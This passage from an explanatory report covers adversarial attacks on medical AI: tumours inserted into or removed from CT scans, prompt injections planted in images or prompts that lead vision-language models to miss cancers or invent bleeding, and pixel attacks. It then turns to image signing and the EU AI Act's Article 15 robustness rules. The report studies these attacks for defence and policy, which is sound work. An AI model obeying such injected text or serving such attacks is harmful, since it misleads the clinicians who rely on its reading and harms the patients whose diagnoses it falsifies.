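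The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre and uses a neural network to fill the gap so that it matches the surrounding tissue. The team trained one network to add cancer, using examples of tumours 10 to 16 mm across, and another to remove it, using examples of tiny benign nodules.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then read 80 scans without knowing that some were altered. The table counts each radiologist's reading of each scan separately.

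| Scans | Readings by radiologists | Wrong diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with tumours added | 90 | 89 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with tumours removed | 90 | 81 | 26 of 30 |
| 20 unaltered | 60 | 1 | 0 of 20 |

The software was a cancer-detection model that had won a $1 million competition. The paper describes it as completely fooled, although it still found cancer in four of the scans with tumours removed.

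The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The attack still succeeded for 60% to 70% of added tumours and 87% to 90% of removed ones (the paper gives inconsistent figures). Simply pasting in a tumour from another scan did not work. One radiologist recognised all ten such fakes, but also called three of ten real tumours fake.

A more robust classifier would not solve the problem of a tumour added to a scan, because the altered scan does show a tumour. A classifier that reports the tumour has read the image correctly, even though the patient does not have it. Robustness could help a classifier correctly label an altered photograph of a harmless mole, because the photograph still shows a harmless mole.

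An added tumour is also more likely than invisible noise to pass an audit, because a specialist will agree with the software. But follow-up care may expose the tampering. The radiologists thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and neither would find cancer in a healthy lung.

Fraudsters can now also generate a whole X-ray. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study that showed 17 radiologists real and AI-generated X-rays. Before they knew its purpose, only 41% noticed the generated images. Once they knew, they told real from fake with 75% average accuracy on images made with ChatGPT. The accuracy of four multimodal models ranged from 57% to 85%. A generated X-ray doesn't come from a real patient, so comparing it with earlier images of the patient it is attributed to might expose it.

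### Attacks on vision-language models

Vision-language models are also open to a simpler attack that uses written instructions, much like the signs that misled experimental driving systems. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) told models, for example, to describe the organ but say it looks healthy. They put these instructions in the text prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. All 18 images showed confirmed cancers. The table shows how often each model missed the cancer.

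| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attacker needs no access to the model, but has to be able to alter the image or the prompt before the model receives it. Clusmann and colleagues name malicious insiders among the possible attackers. Tiny or faint text also worked, though faint text was much less effective against the Claude models. Telling the model to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not protect the other models. Having a second copy of the model check the answer did not protect them either.

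An insurer could benefit from hiding a cancer, but the dermatologist needs a false diagnosis of one. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) showed that false text can cause errors in both directions. The attacker adds text to surgical video between the camera and the model. False claims of bleeding reduced Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%. Across all the tasks, text shown throughout the clip reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50% and GPT-o4-mini-high's from 65% to 24%. The paper mainly considered extortionists and hostile states, who want to cause harm or disruption more than to get a claim approved.

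In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used small pixel changes instead of text. They designed the changes on four public models and tested them on six others, altering only the background around the diseased area, with ε = 16/255. Their main score combines how misleading the diagnosis is with how little the image changes, so it is not a success rate. It was 0.67 for InternVL, an open model, and about 0.41 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper describes its GPT-5 score as nearly double that of the best earlier attack, but its results include an earlier attack that scored 0.33.

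Simple defences, such as adding random noise, weakened the attack. The part of the score that measures misleading diagnoses fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on one open model and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on a medical one. But the team did not adapt the attack to these defences, and attackers have often overcome similar ones in photo classifiers.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that microscope images have little background in which to hide changes. But *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes one faint pattern that, when added to such images, degrades the performance of several models, including models its designers had not used to create it. A fraudster could reuse this pattern instead of designing a new change for every case, but investigators who found it once could then search for it in other images.

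All the models in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be harder to fool.

### Easier ways to cheat

In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. The later studies described here tested attacks in experiments and did not document any cases of fraud.

Ordinary billing fraud, by contrast, is common. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020* includes many examples of *upcoding*, or billing for a more expensive service than the one provided. In one, a provider billed a short visit before a vasectomy as a level 5 consultation, with a full examination and complex decisions. The patient's record supported level 1 at best and lacked even a blood pressure reading.

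Some billing tactics are harder to judge. The Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It suggested billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Each code would be accurate, but doctors would choose the combination to avoid a rejection.

In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) objects that the same method can also correct a mistake. If an insurer's software wrongly refuses treatment, a doctor may reword the record until the software approves the treatment. When the right diagnosis is uncertain, nobody can reliably tell this workaround from an attack. Insurers also have financial interests, and Slee criticises the *Science* article for treating doctors as the main threat.

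Upcoding shows that some doctors have a motive for fraud, but it also gives them less reason to alter images, because a false billing code requires no technical skill and leaves no altered file behind. A doctor would need an image only if the insurer demanded one as proof, and could then submit another patient's image unless the insurer checked whose it was.

Automated approval could create these conditions. A person reviewing every photograph would still recognize an obviously harmless mole, because the added noise is invisible. If software approves claims alone, nobody sees that its diagnosis doesn't match the photograph unless there is an audit. The preprint cites a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. A dermatologist who knew how to alter the photographs could get such operations approved by an image classifier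 meant to prevent this fraud.

Insurers are already automating some decisions. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes an 83-year-old in Seattle whose doctors asked three times for approval of an injection for back pain. After the third refusal, the patient learned that AI had made the decision. In this case software refused treatment, but fraud with altered images would need software that approves treatment without a person checking. Upcoding is probably still the better choice for most fraudsters. Altered images would become more attractive if insurers relied on image classifiers for approval and rarely audited the results.

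### Signing images at capture

Developers could try to make medical classifiers harder to fool through adversarial training, but this usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Preventing some fraud would then mean more wrong diagnoses for honest patients. Hospitals are also slow to update their software. Developers could also try to detect tampering, but a method based on camera noise did not work on Mirsky's scans without modification, because CT scanners produce different noise.

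Finlayson and colleagues favour a procedural defence, which is to store a *hash* of every image when it is captured. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing even one pixel almost certainly produces a different string. An insurer can then compare the hash of the image it receives with the stored one. The scanner can also use a secret key to add a *digital signature*, which lets others verify which device produced the image.

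Suppose the dermatologist submits 300 altered photographs and the insurer audits a random 1% of claims. If auditors spot an altered photograph by eye 5% of the time, the chance of catching at least one is about 14%. If they compare hashes, they catch every altered photograph they audit, and the chance rises to 95%. Software could compare the hash for every claim, and the dermatologist would then almost certainly be caught.

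The same check detects invisible noise, added tumours and text inserted after capture, because it does not depend on what the change looks like. It also detects harmless changes, such as compression, so hospitals would have to keep the original file.

The standard file format for medical scans supported digital signatures in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital system use them. They also found that one hospital sent scans across its network unencrypted. The hospital's supplier of image-storage software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because encryption was not common practice. In 2026, RSNA still listed signing scans at capture among its recommended safeguards.

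Signatures cannot detect anything done before capture. A doctor could put a patch on the lens, photograph another patient's mole, or photograph a printed picture that already contains the changes. Using a printed picture is harder than editing a file because the changes have to survive the printer and the camera. To catch these tricks, an insurer would need other checks, such as comparing the image with earlier ones or having a second doctor examine the patient.

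Slee warns that hashing would also prevent workarounds and reduce doctors to supervised data-entry workers. That concern applies more to billing codes and written records than to images, since few doctors need to alter a scan to get a fair decision. But doctors and patients also need protection from insurers, and a hash that only the insurer can check doesn't provide it. The preprint proposes having an independent organisation process the original images, which would make tampering harder for both sides.

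## The EU AI Act's rule on adversarial examples

Companies and hospitals have mostly decided for themselves whether to sign medical images, test cars on altered signs or test baggage detectors on crafted objects. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, names adversarial examples and will oblige some developers to guard against them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act turns some ethical principles for AI into binding requirements for *high-risk* systems. This legal category leaves out several systems that attackers have good reason to fool.

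### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from their surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires them to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change what a system does or how well it works by exploiting a weakness. Technical measures must, "where appropriate", address several kinds of attack, including poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

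This matches the broad definition of an adversarial example, so a bag packed with crafted metal objects would count.

The measures may "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, so the model does not have to withstand every crafted input. A hospital system that checks the digital signature on each scan would have a measure against altered pixels, even if its classifier were still easy to fool.

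The phrase "where appropriate" leaves the first judgement to the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. A provider whose software reads only signed files straight from a scanner could argue that it needs no further protection against altered files, but this would be hard to argue for software that accepts photographs from outside. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page omits the phrase, but its summaries are not legally binding, according to a notice on the page.

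The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may be harder to interpret. It probably covers a passenger who hides a knife from a scanner. The dermatologist who alters photographs to defraud an insurer is authorised to use the insurer's system but not to submit altered photographs, so a court could read the phrase either way. The list of attacks that follows is not limited by who sends the input, which favours the wider reading that includes the dermatologist.

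### Which systems the rule reaches

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces. The second is through Article 6(1), which covers AI systems that are products regulated by other EU laws, or safety components of such products, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Annex I lists these laws in two sections, and Article 15 applies directly only to products covered by Section A.

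Medical devices are in Section A. Most diagnostic software needs an independent assessment under the EU's medical-device rules, so a company that sold a mole classifier to doctors would have to comply with Article 15. The insurer's classifier is a harder case, because software that only decides whether to pay a claim may not be a medical device. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, and systems that assess risk and set prices in health insurance. It does not clearly cover a private insurer's software for approving claims.

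Civil aviation security and motor vehicles are in Section B, so Article 2(2) exempts these products from most of the Act, including Article 15. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, kept this arrangement and added an article on testing in real-world conditions.

The requirements can still apply indirectly. Article 102 changes the EU's aviation-security regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules for security equipment that uses AI. Articles 107 and 109 do the same for AI safety components in the two main regulations on vehicle approval and safety. These articles bind the Commission rather than manufacturers, so a company that sells baggage software has no duty under Article 15 until the Commission writes one into the aviation rules. The Commission could adopt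 a weaker version of that duty, since it only has to take the Act's requirements "into account".

| System | Place in the Act | Does Article 15 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software that needs independent assessment | Annex I, Section A | Yes |
| Face recognition that searches for banned people | Annex III | Yes |
| Passport gate that compares a traveller with a passport photograph | Exempt from the biometric category | No |
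| Software that finds knives in baggage | Annex I, Section B | No, only through later aviation rules |
| Sign recognition that serves as a safety component of a car | Annex I, Section B | No, only through later vehicle rules |
| Malware and phishing filters | Normally not high-risk | No |

The last row is awkward because these filters face the best-documented attackers. But their makers already have a commercial reason to stop attacks and can update their products within days.

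The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Aviation security and vehicles have no such deadline. According to a recital, which explains the law but is not binding, their rules are expected to incorporate the requirements "in due course".

### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 to products in Annex I. The Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, largely because the technical standards were late. But the articles that amend the aviation and vehicle rules have applied since the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

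A company that lawfully sells one unit of a classifier before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

This could discourage repairs. Suppose a company sells a scan-reading model in 2027 and learns in 2029 that a simple pattern fools it. If retraining the model counted as a significant change in design, the company would take on all the high-risk duties by fixing the flaw, but not by leaving it alone. Guidance could remove the problem by treating security fixes separately.

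The Commission may also reduce the Act's duties for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because a law in Section A already gives equal or better protection. The medical-device regulation has general rules on software security but does not mention adversarial examples, so the case for dropping the Act's rule on them looks weak.

Some other systems may be able to comply through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets that law's conditions also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so their makers can't use this route.

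### What a provider would have to show

Article 15 does not specify an attacker, a test method or a success rate, but other parts of the Act require the provider to choose some of these. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has set beforehand, and Annex IV requires the technical file to describe the tests and the metrics for robustness. Article 13 requires the instructions for users to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested.

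A provider could therefore choose the attacks itself and report that its classifier withstood 90% of them. An assessor might object that the attacks were too weak, but could not cite a number in the Act. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists the thoroughness of robustness tests and the strength of security measures among the questions that must be judged in context. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

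*Harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to fill in the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to have met the legal requirement it covers.

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

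The most important standard for adversarial examples is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard that went out for comment in May. The standards bodies plan to publish it in January 2027. Its table of contents lists measures against adversarial attacks, a procedure for identifying the relevant attacks, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. A provider that followed it would probably have to describe a threat model, which Article 15 does not explicitly require.

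The draft says it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but its introduction also gives providers a good deal of discretion. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. The introduction also says that no measure can guarantee protection against all attacks. The German standards body DIN (2026) sells the full text from €149.80. Free samples end before the clauses on testing, so they don't show whether the criteria include a required success rate.

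Progress on robustness is harder to follow. In November 2025, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, listed prEN 18229-2 as a draft on accuracy and robustness. By September 2026, the site was using that number for a draft on transparency. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but sets no deadline.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure to speed up the work, which lets the standards bodies skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation goes well. They then leave any comments for the next version, so the first version could still include a weak test that a reviewer had already criticised. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that European Ombudswoman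 Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the development of AI standards more transparent.

### Vehicle rules and American practice

Carmakers already have cybersecurity duties under UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient" tests of its protections before approval. It must also watch for new attacks after the cars are on the road.

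An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, such as forged messages from other vehicles and false satellite-positioning signals. It does not list adversarial examples or altered road signs. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, which could include them. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign does not touch any component of the car. An approval authority could reasonably decide that stickers fall under the rules on ordinary driving safety instead.

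The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, is more explicit in its voluntary 2022 guidance on vehicle cybersecurity, where it asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs and attacks that make machine-learning software detect things that are not there. The tests on production cars suggest that these false detections deserve particular attention, because some cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it once.

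For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for a threat model more directly than the AI Act does. Its cybersecurity guidance recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model and security test results when they apply to sell a device. Draft guidance from January 2025 on devices that use AI lists crafted inputs among the threats to consider. US law also requires makers of internet-capable devices to have a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after sale. The FDA does not set a perturbation budget or a maximum attack success rate, so its reviewers judge the evidence case by case, much as European assessors will.

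Airport equipment is different, because US detection standards do contain numbers, though the public documents do not apply them to crafted inputs.

### Fixed scores or a duty to manage risk

A fixed score would be easier to enforce than a duty to do what is appropriate. Buyers could compare products, and a provider could not pass by choosing a weak attack. But a classifier has no single robustness score, because its accuracy depends on the attack used to test it. Suppose a standard required 48% accuracy under attack on small photographs with ε = 8/255. The network that Mądry's team trained in 2017 would pass if the tester used one gradient step (56.1%) or seven steps of PGD (50.0%), but fail if the tester used twenty steps (45.8%).

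The standard could specify the attack as well, but developers would then design their products to withstand that attack. Many published defences looked strong for this reason until someone adapted an attack to them. A test written into a standard may also stay there for years. A pixel budget would be the wrong measure for a baggage scanner, because its attackers manipulate objects rather than pixels.

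Risk-based duties avoid these problems because a provider can consider the whole system, including officers, signatures and limits on queries. They suit products as different as a scan reader and a face-recognition camera. But they let the provider decide which attackers are realistic, and a company has little reason to look hard for an attack that would delay its product.

A standard could combine the two by fixing the attacker's goal, access and time, and the outcome to measure, while letting independent testers choose the attack. For a baggage detector, the testers might be given the model's weights and a month to prepare, and the score would be the share of bags with knives that raise no alarm. If 29 bags crafted by one method all raised an alarm, and the results were independent, the testers could be 95% confident that the detector catches at least 90% of bags crafted that way, since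 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

That confidence would not extend to bags crafted by a better method, so the laboratory would have to repeat the test as attacks improved. Manufacturers would also have to trust the laboratory with their model weights. The European draft's clauses on attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria could accommodate such a test, but for baggage detectors the Commission would still have to add the test to the aviation rules.
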